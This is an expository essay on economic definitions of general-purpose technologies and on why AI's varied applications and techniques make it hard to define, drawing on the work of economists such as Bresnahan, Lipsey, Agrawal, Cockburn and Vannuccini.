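# Why AI's breadth makes it hard to define by its applications

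## What a general-purpose technology is and what a definition has to do

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The steam engine and electricity are the usual examples, and economists now often include artificial intelligence (AI). Before anyone can measure or regulate AI, someone has to define it, and small differences in wording can change what counts a lot. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau changed a few words in the question it asks businesses about AI, and the measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10% to 17%. Someone who saw only the two percentages would probably think adoption had boomed.

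The term "general-purpose technology" also needs a definition, and economists have argued about it since the 1990s. Several of the difficulties in defining AI first came up in that debate, over cases such as ships and screws.

### The three criteria

The concept of a general-purpose technology comes from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's 1995 paper "General Purpose Technologies: 'Engines of Growth?'" Their criteria are wide applicability, continuing improvement and complementary innovation. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018) restate these as applications across many sectors, rapid improvement in the technology itself, and further innovation in the sectors that apply it.

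The steam engine meets all three. *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure* (Cave, Waterson and Battisti, 2023) describes how the engineer Richard Trevithick worked on improving the engines that pumped water out of Cornish tin mines, and also put a steam engine on rails. In 1814 George Stephenson designed a locomotive with flanged wheels, which reduced the problems caused by weak rails. A machine for draining mines came to be used in transport, and the railway builders' inventions made it more valuable there.

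Electricity changed how factories were laid out. In a steam-powered factory, one central shaft drove all the machines, and those that needed the most power had to stand closest to it. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey explain in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that putting an electric motor on each machine let owners arrange machines in the order of production, and that this layout, together with better cutting tools, prepared the way for Ford's assembly line. Cheaper power was the smaller part of the gain. Electricity also made new products possible. Lipsey (2007) remarks in *Technological Transformation, IPRs and Second Best Theory* that nobody could have made a vacuum cleaner by attaching a steam engine to a carpet sweeper.

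The criteria also reinforce one another. When the sector that makes the technology improves it, inventing new uses becomes more profitable for the sectors that use it. Those new uses enlarge the market, which makes the next improvement more profitable for the maker. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called this "dual inducement". Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, stress that the cycle can be vicious as well as virtuous. As an invented example, suppose that a chip maker and a maker of hospital equipment each consider an investment that costs 3. If both invest, each earns 5 and so gains 2. If only one invests, it earns 2 and loses 1, while the other gets nothing. Each firm does best to invest only if it expects the other to invest, so the same technology and costs can lead to a lot of invention or to none.

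The difficulty grows when many industries use the technology. An advance in one industry encourages improvements in the technology that help all the others, but as Cockburn and colleagues note, the industry that made the advance can rarely capture these wider gains. Each industry therefore tends to invest less than would be best for all of them together. Economists care whether something is a general-purpose technology mainly because, if it is, markets may underinvest in it and its largest effects may show up far from the firms that make it.

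Wide applicability is the least clear of the three. It excludes some important inventions, such as nuclear power and fMRI, a method of brain scanning, which *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) describes as having a large impact but applying to too few sectors. But "wide" can refer to how many different things a technology does or to how many industries use it. A computer is wide in both senses. *Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity, AI and military strength, gives the screw as an example of a technology that is wide in only one. Screws have a wide range of uses because industries of every kind use them, but little variety of uses because those industries all use them to fasten things together.

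### The Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar definition

Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar proposed a stricter definition in their book *Economic Transformations* (2005). They define a general-purpose technology as a single generic technology, recognizable as such over its whole lifetime, that starts with much scope for improvement and eventually comes into wide use, with many different uses and many spillover effects. Their term "spillover" covers cases where one technology makes others possible or changes them, whether or not anyone pays for the benefit.

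The new element is the requirement that a technology stay recognizable as a single thing. A definition needs something like this because a technology that keeps improving eventually looks nothing like its early form, and a historian tracing it needs a reason to call it the same technology. The electronic computer of 1945, for example, was very different from that of 1960. In their later review, Bekar and colleagues answer that the technology is the body of knowledge about how to do a certain job, and that the machines only embody that knowledge at a given date. On this view, electricity is the knowledge of how to generate and distribute current. That knowledge covered the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line, none of which was the critical invention.

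Even so, people who know the history well disagree about where one technology stops and another starts. The economic historian Alexander Field objected that the critical step toward commercial electric power was the steam turbine, not the dynamo. Bekar and colleagues reply that the steam turbine only complemented electricity and was never part of it. The choice of boundary also affects the count. The 2005 book treats the computer and the Internet as separate general-purpose technologies, but by 2007 Lipsey reported that he and his colleagues had merged them into one, "programmable computing networks". This reflected a change in the researchers' view of the boundary, not a change in computers.

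The later review also relaxes the wording, so that a general-purpose technology may be a "single technology, or closely related group of technologies". It gives two versions of the remaining criteria. The narrower version requires many uses across most of the economy. The broader one requires only that most of the economy use the technology widely, so it includes the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship, each of which has one generic use. Both versions still require that the technology keep evolving and enable a cascade of further inventions. Bekar and colleagues prefer the broader version, partly because they want to study how several such technologies interact.

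That choice makes it harder to rule technologies out. Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, asks why ships are on the list of general-purpose technologies when screws, which complement almost any mechanical construction, are not. The narrower version would exclude the screw because it does only one thing, but it would exclude the ship for the same reason. Under the broader version, that reason no longer applies, and excluding the screw depends on judging how much it evolved and how much invention followed from it.

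For AI, the words "closely related group" may be the most important part of the definition. *Position* (2023), a critique of common claims about large language models (the systems behind chatbots), uses the older wording and denies that such models are a single generic technology. The newer wording weakens that objection, but it is hard to say by how much, because Bekar and colleagues give no measure of how close the relation has to be.

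### From the criteria to a definition of AI

Many economists think AI is a general-purpose technology. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes that it meets all three of the usual criteria. The OECD's *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?* finds that generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, has considerable potential to meet them. Vannuccini and Prytkova are among those who doubt that the concept fits AI.

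The criteria describe a kind of technology, but they cannot define AI, because one must already know what counts as AI to apply them to it. For example, judging whether AI is pervasive requires deciding which firms and products have AI in them. *An evolutionary view on the emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adds that AI's pervasiveness is particularly hard to measure because developers can embed AI in so many other technologies. A navigation app or a bank's fraud check may contain some AI even if no one sells or buys it under that name.

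Broadly, there are two ways to define AI. A list definition names the applications or techniques that count as AI. The applications might include credit scoring and medical imaging, and the techniques might include logical rules, search, regression and neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights). A functional definition classifies a system by what it does, such as inferring outputs from inputs, regardless of its technique or use.

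A list is easy to check, but somebody has to decide what goes on it and may use different reasons for different entries. Lipsey's list of about two dozen general-purpose technologies includes the medieval heavy plough. He concedes in a note that the plough lacks multiple uses, but keeps it because it transformed agriculture, which was possibly 95% of the economy at the time. That reason is sensible, but a reader could not have predicted it from the criteria.

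A functional definition avoids this kind of case-by-case decision, provided that people can agree on the function. This is hard even for the steam engine. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg suggested that its generic function was rotary motion. Historians objected, and Bekar and colleagues agree with them, because the engine at first produced back-and-forth motion and one could equally say that its real function was to provide power in any location. Bekar and colleagues left the generic function out of their own criteria partly to avoid "fruitless arguments" of this sort. A functional definition of AI can't avoid them, because the function is the whole definition.

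### How to tell whether a definition is any good

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers things it shouldn't. Defining AI as "software that makes predictions from data" would include a spreadsheet that draws a trend line through last year's sales. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out things that belong. Defining AI as "programs that reason by logical rules" would exclude every neural network. A definition is stable if it picks out the same kind of thing over time and when different people apply it. "Programs that do what only humans could do until recently" is not stable, because a chess program would meet the definition in one decade but not the next.

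Fixing a definition that is too broad often makes it too narrow. Field pointed out that the felt-tipped pen is in a sense general-purpose, though it was only a marginal improvement on what people had before. Bekar and colleagues can exclude it because one of their six criteria for a general-purpose technology is that it has no close substitutes, and a felt-tipped pen has plenty. Cave and colleagues think this test is far too strict. Almost every technology on the usual lists has some substitute, and in the 1930s the gas and electricity industries were competing hard for the household market. Taken literally, the test could exclude electricity as well as the pen. Bekar and colleagues would presumably answer that gas cannot run a computer. That is true, but it makes the result depend on which uses and which date one considers.

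A definition can also go wrong by assuming the answer to a question people want to study. Some economists define a general-purpose technology partly by its effects on the whole economy; in 2005, Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau required a "protracted aggregate impact". Bekar and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to ask whether general-purpose technologies always have such an impact, because any technology without one is excluded. They give lasers as a counterexample. Hospitals, shops and astronomers all use lasers, and many later inventions depend on them, but lasers caused no great upheaval because they fitted into the existing economy. Similarly, if "AI" meant only software that replaces human work, a study of whether AI replaces human work could only find that it does.

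### What economists and lawmakers need

Economists mostly need comparable counts. An adoption rate, the share of firms or workers who report using AI, is useful mainly when compared with last year's rate or another country's. If one country's survey mentions speech recognition and its neighbor's does not, some of the gap between their adoption rates will come from the questionnaires. For these comparisons, the boundary of what counts as AI can be somewhat arbitrary as long as everyone uses the same one.

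A definition can also leave some cases in doubt. Bekar and colleagues accept that general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. They say the electronic computer clearly was not one in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that people can argue about when it changed. They compare this to how economists call some industries capital-intensive even though the ratio of capital to output varies more or less continuously. A theory can remain usable despite some uncertainty about borderline cases, and so can a statistic if those cases are few or statisticians treat them consistently.

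Lawmakers are in a different position, because the cases near the line are the ones that end up in court. A firm needs to know whether the rules for AI apply to a product before selling it, and a judge can't rule that the product is AI to a certain degree. An arbitrary boundary is also harder to defend in law, since it puts costs on one firm and spares a competitor whose product does much the same thing. Firms also adjust to a legal definition, which they have little reason to do for a survey. If a statute lists techniques, a developer may be able to escape it by switching to one that isn't listed.

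These needs conflict most when the technology changes. If a new technique spreads quickly, legislators will want to amend the definition at once so that the rules cover it. A statistician who makes the same amendment breaks the series and can no longer tell how much of the next rise in the adoption rate is real, unless the agency pays to ask both the old and new questions for a while. Legislators may also have good reasons for a boundary that would be useless for counting. For example, they might exclude spam filters because the filters do little harm, but a national adoption rate based on that statute would then omit one of the most common uses of AI in business.

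## The argument that wide use and varied techniques defeat a definition

People often blame the difficulty of defining AI on its many uses. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) suggests that the number of applications is "perhaps contributing to definitional complexity". Programs that play games, write text, predict protein structures and diagnose eye diseases are all called AI, and Schuett (2019) argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that any definition broad enough to cover them all will be vague and over-inclusive.

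Uses are only half of the argument, though. The fuller version also concerns techniques, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has applications in most industries and people keep finding new ones, so a list of applications is never complete.
2. Ordinary software, or a person with a rulebook, can also do most of these jobs. Even a complete list would therefore take in systems that aren't AI.
3. A list of techniques has to join methods that share no mechanism, such as logical rules and neural networks, and it goes out of date as researchers invent new ones.
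4. Each application can use several techniques, and each technique serves many applications. Settling one list therefore doesn't settle the other.
5. So no list definition of AI is stable.

The five steps concern only lists, so a functional definition of AI might still work. The conclusion that AI has no stable definition at all requires the extra premise that functional definitions fail too.

A single technique can have many applications. Schuett notes that developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, in games, robotics and recommender systems. Different techniques can also serve the same application. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, point out that both a large language model and XGBoost, a far smaller method that combines many decision trees, can help detect breast cancer in medical images.

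### A grid of applications and techniques

The grid below lists four applications against three groups of techniques. Regression here means fitting a formula to past data by choosing a weight for each input.

| | Hand-written rules or search | Regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A program that looks many moves ahead and scores positions with an expert's formula | The same program, with the formula's weights fitted to past games | A network that learns to judge positions by playing itself |
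| Credit scoring | A loan officer's points table | A formula fitted to past repayment records | A network that learns from the same records |
| Speech recognition | A search through possible sentences, using rules about how words sound | A formula that tells recordings of "yes" from recordings of "no" | A network that turns speech into text |
| Protein design | A search for the sequence with the lowest energy, using a formula from physics | A formula that predicts from lab tests which mutations will help | A network that proposes new proteins |

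Finding errors in a list requires some view of the right answer. Suppose that AI includes the four neural networks and the chess program that searches, but excludes the points table and the credit regression, which banks used for decades without calling it AI. The other five cells are open to dispute.

A list of applications can only include or exclude whole rows. A list of chess and speech recognition omits the neural networks for credit scoring and protein design. Adding credit scoring includes its neural network, but also its points table and regression. Because every row contains a neural network, a list that includes them all must include all twelve cells.

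A definition that lists techniques includes or excludes whole columns. Listing only neural networks correctly includes four cells but omits the chess program that uses search. Adding rules and search includes that program, along with the points table. Adding regression, as many machine learning textbooks do, again includes all twelve cells.

One could instead name the cells one by one. Schuett recommends something like this for regulation, such as a rule that covers only facial recognition for law enforcement that uses supervised learning (learning from labeled examples). This works in a grid this small, but 50 applications and 20 techniques would make 1,000 cells, and each new application would add 20 more. Each decision would also need a reason. Schuett's is the risk a system poses, which is a reason to regulate the system but not to call it AI. Schuett therefore advises lawmakers not to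 use the term "AI" to set the scope of their rules.

The grid also shows a limit of the argument, because anyone who objects that a list wrongly includes the points table must already have some idea of what AI is. They can have that idea without a definition, since people can recognize clear cases of many things they can't define. The argument therefore shows that lists fail to capture the idea, but not that the idea doesn't exist.

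### Electricity as a counterexample

Electricity has at least as many uses as AI, and most of them, like AI's, have alternatives. Gas can light a room, for example, and steam can drive a machine. Yet electricity is easy to define because physicists define it by a principle, the presence and movement of electric charge. A list of appliances would define it poorly, but the principle makes such a list unnecessary. Breadth of use therefore doesn't by itself make something impossible to define.

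The natural answer, that AI has no such principle because its techniques vary so much, isn't quite enough to defeat a definition. Varied techniques are no obstacle if they have a common product that people can identify without knowing which technique produced it. Electricity, for example, is generated in different ways. A battery uses a chemical reaction, a power station spins a magnet inside a coil, and a solar panel uses light, but all three produce current, which the same meter can detect. The argument succeeds only if AI lacks a common product of this sort.

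Computation is one candidate, since almost everything in the grid runs on a computer. But payroll software does too, so a definition based on computation would be far too broad.

AI techniques are also less varied than the argument implies. Regression and neural networks both work by choosing numerical weights so that the outputs fit the examples, and a logistic regression, the usual kind in credit scoring, is mathematically a neural network with a single unit. Hand-written rules and search don't work this way. Vannuccini and Prytkova make the same distinction, between a symbolic approach that follows explicit rules and a connectionist one that infers regularities from data, and then confine their analysis to connectionist AI. Restricting the definition in this way gives AI a shared mechanism, learning from data, but it excludes Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion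 Garry Kasparov in 1997, and includes the regression used in credit scoring.

Some critics see that overlap with older methods as the main problem. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) attributes the lack of an exact definition to AI's intersections with fields such as statistics and signal processing. This is almost the opposite of the complaint that AI techniques have nothing in common with one another, since the objection here is that they share too much with techniques outside AI.

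The claim that technique lists date quickly also needs some qualification. Regression is about two centuries old and still belongs on such lists, so they become outdated mostly because they omit new techniques. Schuett considers definitions by technique precise and easy to apply, and says only that it is highly uncertain whether developers will still use today's techniques.

Luccioni and LaCroix distinguish the question of whether AI is a single kind of technology from the question of whether there are agreed conditions for counting as AI. They hold that uncertainty about one doesn't entail uncertainty about the other. If they are right, someone could show that AI techniques have no underlying features in common without showing that AI lacks a workable criterion.

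### The AI effect and the word "intelligence"

The meaning of "AI" might have drifted even if AI had only one use and one technique. People tend to stop calling a task AI once machines do it well, a pattern known as the AI effect. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give chess as the example in their introduction to a collection of papers on the economics of AI. Beating a human expert at chess would have counted as artificial intelligence until Deep Blue did it, and afterward people called chess computer science. A chess program that uses search would therefore stop counting as AI even though its code had not changed.

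Schuett replies that the AI effect changes only what people generally consider AI, and that a specific written definition can survive it. This is right for a definition like "a program that searches through possible moves", which covers Deep Blue today just as it did in 1997. It is less convincing when a definition refers to current opinion or practice. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines AI partly by "tasks normally requiring human intelligence", and a task that machines do every day no longer normally requires human intelligence. Agrawal and colleagues call that definition "broad and fluid". MIT Horizon's *What is AI?* suggests that "intelligence" in the name essentially meant "impressive" by the standards of what computers could do at the time, and was never a technical term.

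The label can also come to cover more things. Luccioni and LaCroix observe that calling something AI confers prestige and suggests technical sophistication, which gives sellers a reason to use the word for ordinary software. People can therefore stop calling older successes AI while they start using the term for weak new cases.

Disagreement about what intelligence means is another problem, separate from AI's breadth. *Challenges for an Ontology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes the variation in definitions of AI more to "intelligence" than to "artificial". The disagreement is older than computers, so AI's many applications can't have caused it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) quote a psychologist who in 1921 defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge possessed, and another, Edwin Boring, who in 1923 defined it as whatever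 intelligence tests measure.

A definition of AI may not have to wait until researchers settle what counts as intelligent. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 researchers in fields from machine learning to neuroscience. The respondents agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence. Only 29% regarded the language systems of the time as intelligent, and only 16.2% saw developing intelligent systems as a research goal. Newer models may have changed some minds. Still, if so many researchers can work on or alongside "AI" without thinking it intelligent, the phrase probably works more like a name than a description.

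Counting different wordings may also exaggerate the disagreement, because two people can use different words for much the same idea. *Defining definition* (2021), which used text mining on definitions of AI, found that even the most common way of classifying it, as a "branch of computer science", had only a 15% probability of occurring, and concluded that the definitions had not converged on a dominant one. But according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Hutter surveyed some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one sentence. Economists have since borrowed that sentence as a definition of AI.

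### Functional definitions from economists

Prediction is probably the best-known candidate for a product common to all AI, as current is to generators. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, argue that the recent advances in AI all make prediction cheaper. They define prediction as using known information to generate new information, which includes assessing whether a payment already made was fraudulent. They distinguish it from judgment, which is working out how good or bad each outcome would be. A program might estimate a 5% chance that a card payment is fraudulent, but the bank still has to decide how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer. Economists can study how cheaper prediction changes the value of judgment without knowing which technique made the prediction.

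As a definition of AI, however, this is too broad. Payroll software uses known hours and wage rates to generate new information about pay, and a pocket calculator would qualify too. Agrawal and colleagues clearly don't intend this, because they deny that the rule-based systems of the 1960s and 1970s, which became very good at chess, were prediction technologies. Yet a chess program also fits their wording, since it turns a known position into a recommended move. To exclude it, they would need to add a condition, presumably that the system learns from data.

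With that addition, the definition covers exactly the regression and neural network columns of the grid, so it leaves out Deep Blue and includes the credit regression. Agrawal and colleagues accept the inclusion, and mention linear regression and maximum likelihood (a general way of fitting statistical models) among the tools of machine learning. Including regression does little harm for their purpose, since better data and faster computers improved the older methods too, but it would badly inflate a count of AI users.

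Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, quote a different definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is Legg and Hutter's sentence, which they meant as a definition of intelligence in general. They also gave it a mathematical form:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward it can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. The sum runs over $E$, the set of all environments that a computer could in principle model and whose total rewards are finite. Simpler environments count for more, so an environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

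The formula places no limits on an agent's inner workings, so it can handle the variety of techniques. But it only gives a score, and even a program that acts at random, a thermostat or a dog would get one. Turning the score into a definition of AI requires a cutoff. Legg and Hutter reason that Deep Blue would score below a very simple learner that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess. A cutoff low enough to include Deep Blue would therefore also include that learner and much else. Raising it enough to exclude trivial programs would probably also exclude most of the grid, including the neural network for credit scoring. Nobody could apply the cutoff exactly anyway, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment.

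Aghion and colleagues hardly use the definition once they start modeling. They treat AI as the latest stage in a process of automation that runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. In their basic model, each task uses labor until someone automates it, and then it uses capital. Nothing in the equations distinguishes AI from a power loom. They see this as an advantage because it lets them use historical evidence on growth and automation. That seems reasonable for a growth model, but it makes the model compatible with almost any definition of AI.

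Taddy (2019), in *The Technological Elements of Artificial Intelligence*, defines AI most strictly. Taddy separates machine learning, which recognizes patterns and makes predictions, from AI, which solves a complex problem by splitting it into many simple prediction tasks and giving each one to a machine learning algorithm. Taddy's example is a system with 163 components that Maluuba, a Microsoft-owned company, built to play *Ms. Pac-Man*. A separate neural network for each cell of the board outputs a direction, other networks track the characters, and the system gives most weight to the outputs for cells near Ms. Pac-Man. The engineers had to understand the game to divide it up this way, and Taddy regards such knowledge as an essential part of AI.

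This excludes the calculator and the single credit regression, but it could include a slightly larger system of regressions. Suppose a bank fits one regression to predict default, another to predict fraud and another to predict early repayment, then combines their predictions by a rule to make decisions that loan officers used to make. The bank has split a complicated job into simple predictions, using only ordinary statistics. Taddy gives no minimum number of components that would exclude this system.

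The account is also too narrow. It leaves out Deep Blue and any single neural network that reads medical scans, and it fits large language models awkwardly, since one network can now do many tasks that engineers once had to divide up by hand. Taddy's description of AI as solving problems previously reserved for humans brings back the AI effect.

These failures give the extra premise some support because they are similar. Wording broad enough to cover all the techniques that people call AI also tends to cover ordinary statistics or software, and the narrower versions exclude Deep Blue. This doesn't prove that every functional definition must fail, and lawmakers have tried other wordings.

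### Whether vague edges matter

One could accept all of this and still argue that it doesn't matter, since many useful concepts have vague edges. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a 2016 Stanford report, suggests that the lack of a precise definition has probably helped the field grow, because researchers kept working with only a rough sense of direction. It places calculators, thermostats and human brains on one spectrum of intelligence, along which they differ in qualities such as speed, autonomy and generality. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning* agrees that trying to make a vague term absolutely precise is often pointless, but adds that vagueness can cause problems in policy.

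The philosopher Rudolf Carnap offered a way to choose a definition without claiming that it is the only correct one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) applies his four tests: a scientific definition should be similar to the everyday meaning, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning useful for stating general laws. A definition can give up some similarity to be more fruitful. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales, and zoologists adopted a narrower concept that left them out. By the same reasoning, an economist may define AI as prediction and leave out Deep Blue if the definition leads to good economics.

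This works best for an author who can state the definition at the start of a paper, and less well when readers combine papers that chose different definitions. In their introduction, Agrawal and colleagues find three concepts of AI in a single volume: machine learning, a general intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence, and automation. This makes the term "AI" ambiguous, which is a different problem from vagueness. A study of factory robots and a study of language models may both be clear and still be about different things. Chen recounts how Carnap found a similar confusion over "probability", which people used for both degree of confirmation and long-run frequency. Carnap gave the two concepts separate names.

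Schuett answers the reply about vague edges more directly. Courts do cope with vague terms, but some terms are vaguer than others, and Schuett thinks "AI" is among the vaguest. Leaving the definition to judges would give them the same problem to solve.

The grid partly supports this. Five of its twelve cells were open to dispute, which is a large share for borderline cases. But for a statistic, the number of firms in each cell matters more than the number of disputed cells. Few firms design proteins by any method, while a great many fit regressions to their customer records. If regression is a doubtful case, the vague part of the concept may well contain more firms than the clear part.

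## Whether AI is one technology, several, or a system

Calling AI a general-purpose technology assumes that it is a single technology, an assumption Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar built into their definition. According to the argument from breadth, however, AI is not a single technology because its techniques share no common mechanism. AI's breadth is therefore a reason to call it a general-purpose technology, but also a reason to doubt that it is one technology.

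One can respond to this problem by defending the label for AI as a whole, applying it only to part of AI, or replacing it with a category meant for systems. One can also argue that AI's techniques are merging, so that AI is becoming a single technology even if it wasn't one before.

### The case for AI as a whole

The fullest recent check against the usual criteria is *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025). They ask whether generative AI resembles the light bulb or the dynamo. The light bulb raised productivity by letting people see their work better, but the gains stopped growing once every workplace had bulbs. The dynamo, which generates electric current, kept improving and led factory owners to reorganize production, so its gains kept coming for much longer.

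They find the evidence weakest for wide use. Nearly 40% of working-age Americans in one survey had used generative AI, but few firms other than large corporations had adopted it, and only about 4% of job postings were related to AI. The evidence for further inventions is somewhat better, and includes chat interfaces, coding assistants, and robots that take instructions from a model.

The evidence is clearest on continuing improvement. Baily and colleagues count only improvements at a given cost, because a better model that costs proportionally more to build doesn't raise productivity. Progress was still fast by that standard. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of computing fell by about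 24% a year.

They conclude that the case for generative AI as a general-purpose technology is compelling. They deliberately limited the question to generative AI rather than AI as a whole, partly because the "broad and varied use" of the term "AI" makes it hard to discuss its effects coherently. Some of their evidence is broader, though. Few surveys ask about generative AI separately, so they use trends in AI generally as a stand-in. One of their examples of a further invention is software that JPMorgan Chase used to review contracts in 2017, five years before ChatGPT.

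Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, have since restated the conclusion more broadly in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They cite Baily and colleagues and write that "AI appears to have all three characteristics", but explain in a footnote that they mainly mean generative AI. The two papers also draw the boundary of the technology differently. Carollo and colleagues list chips among the related products that AI has stimulated, whereas Baily and colleagues count better chips as improvements in the core technology.

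AI as a whole does not qualify as a general-purpose technology just because generative AI does. Any category that contains a general-purpose technology will pass the three usual tests. "Electric motors and umbrellas", for example, is a category in very wide use, part of it keeps improving, and it has prompted a great many inventions. It fails to qualify because a general-purpose technology must be a single technology or a closely related group. Extending the label from generative AI to all of AI therefore requires showing that the parts of AI form such a group, which neither paper tries to do.

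Baily and colleagues' description of AI suggests that defining it by how it works would be hard. They write that AI systems work by fitting mathematical models to patterns in training data. But their history of the field includes MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections using rules that specialists supplied. MYCIN learned nothing from data, so their description doesn't cover it.

### The case for learning alone

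Cockburn and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing AI into three fields. Symbolic systems, such as MYCIN, apply logical rules to symbols. Robotics covers machines that sense their surroundings and respond to them. Learning covers neural networks and other programs that adjust themselves to data. In 2018 they thought work on symbolic systems had stalled, and they described the typical industrial robot as a sophisticated machine tool without much AI in it.

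They ask whether each kind of AI applies across many sectors and whether it is an "invention of a method of invention". The phrase comes from the economist Zvi Griliches, who used it for hybrid corn. Crossing inbred lines gave breeders a way to produce new varieties for many localities, which was worth far more than any one variety. Lenses are another example, since they made microscopes and telescopes possible, and these mattered more in the long run than spectacles.

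A factory robot that repeats one programmed movement neither spreads through many sectors nor changes how research is done. The algorithms behind fMRI brain scans changed how researchers study the brain, but they have little use elsewhere. Robots that sense and react, such as self-driving vehicles, could spread through many sectors without changing how research is done. Cockburn and colleagues think only deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is likely to do both.

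To test this, they collected academic publications on AI from 1990 to 2015 by keyword, and US patents from 1990 to 2014 by keyword and patent class. They sorted both by field and labeled the small remainder general AI.

| Field | Publications | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 58,853 (61%) | 3,832 (28%) |
| Robotics | 20,655 (22%) | 5,524 (41%) |
| Symbolic systems | 11,938 (12%) | 3,930 (29%) |
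| All, including general AI | 95,840 | 13,615 |

The main evidence is a change in where researchers published. The number of learning papers outside computer science more than doubled in the seven years after 2009, reaching just under half of all AI publications. In medicine, for example, learning papers rose from 231 in 2004–2006 to 516 in 2013–2015, while robotics papers rose only from 69 to 83.

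The evidence is less one-sided in other fields. Cockburn and colleagues give figures for eleven subjects outside computer science, and in six of them, including physics, chemistry and materials science, robotics papers grew by a larger percentage than learning papers. Robotics usually started from a low base. In materials science, robotics papers rose from 36 to 225, while learning papers rose from 209 to 429. Still, growth from a low base is what one would expect of a technology spreading into new fields. The patent data favor robotics outright, although Cockburn and colleagues note that growth in learning patents sped up near the end of the period and that patents take time to issue.

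Their classification also makes robotics a candidate, since it treats robots that sense and react as general-purpose. Learning differs mainly in its use in research, which is a good reason for economists to care about it but isn't one of the three usual criteria. If both learning and robotics qualify, "AI" is a word like "transport", which covers the railway and the motor vehicle. Many lists count each of these as a general-purpose technology, and nobody needs to decide whether transport itself is one.

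The division depends on whether the fields can be kept apart. Cockburn and colleagues found 98,124 publications and dropped the ones that combined fields. The final sample was only about 2% smaller, so mixed work seems to have been rare, at least as far as keywords could detect it. That supports treating the fields as separate in 2015, but it is less clear that they are separate now. A robot steered by a neural network belongs to both learning and robotics, and applying the same rule to current papers would probably discard some of the most active work in either field.

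### The case for a system

Vannuccini and Prytkova also confine themselves to AI that learns from data, but conclude that even this is not a general-purpose technology. They check it against the three usual criteria and two others: whether it has close substitutes and why its effects take time to appear.

Vannuccini and Prytkova distinguish a technology with many uses from one that is widely used. AI had many uses. In 2019, employers in all twenty US sectors for which they give figures advertised AI jobs. But such jobs were only 2.4% of postings in the top sector, information, and 0.5% or less in twelve of the others. In a government survey about 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning. They infer that AI had a shallow connection with most industries and depended on a few, such as online retail and advertising.

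This was reasonable in 2021 but is now dated. All of the data predate ChatGPT, and Carollo and colleagues now find adoption growing rapidly among both consumers and firms. They add that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the distinction between having many uses and being widely used is still useful, though it no longer gives such a clear answer.

Vannuccini and Prytkova accept that AI improves and prompts further inventions, but they think it doesn't do so in the way a general-purpose technology does. In the standard theory, many industries use one central technology. With AI, different industries create demand for different parts. A maker of self-driving cars wants accurate algorithms and chips that don't drain the battery. A drug company wants algorithms whose results it can explain, and access to medical records. Progress in one part often depends on progress in another,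 so it can be hard to say which improved first.

They argue that other methods could do most of AI's jobs, perhaps less efficiently, and that the industries using AI would not collapse without it. As with gas and electricity, whether this is true depends heavily on the date and the particular use. They also argue that electricity spread slowly because its users had to rebuild their factories, whereas AI is held up by producers who lack data, chips or skilled staff. Baily and colleagues instead expect generative AI to take time mainly because firms that use it must reorganize, much as they did for electricity and computers.

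Vannuccini and Prytkova call AI a large technical system rather than a general-purpose technology. The idea comes from the historian of technology Thomas Hughes and others, who applied it to railways, telephone networks and electricity supply. Such a system includes the equipment, the firms that build and run it, and the rules they follow. AI's main parts are algorithms, computing power and data, each with its own industry. Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for a part that falls behind and holds up the rest. Vannuccini and Prytkova give the example of computer chips whose design didn't suit neural networks.

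Vannuccini and Prytkova argue that a system should be judged by its size rather than its pervasiveness. A technology can be large because every sector uses it a little, or because a single sector uses it heavily. A system can also be large because it covers a lot of territory, has many users, involves big organizations or has far-reaching effects. They consider size easier to measure than pervasiveness, but it is also an easier criterion to meet. Banking, television and the oil industry are all large in several of these ways, so size does little to distinguish AI from other systems.

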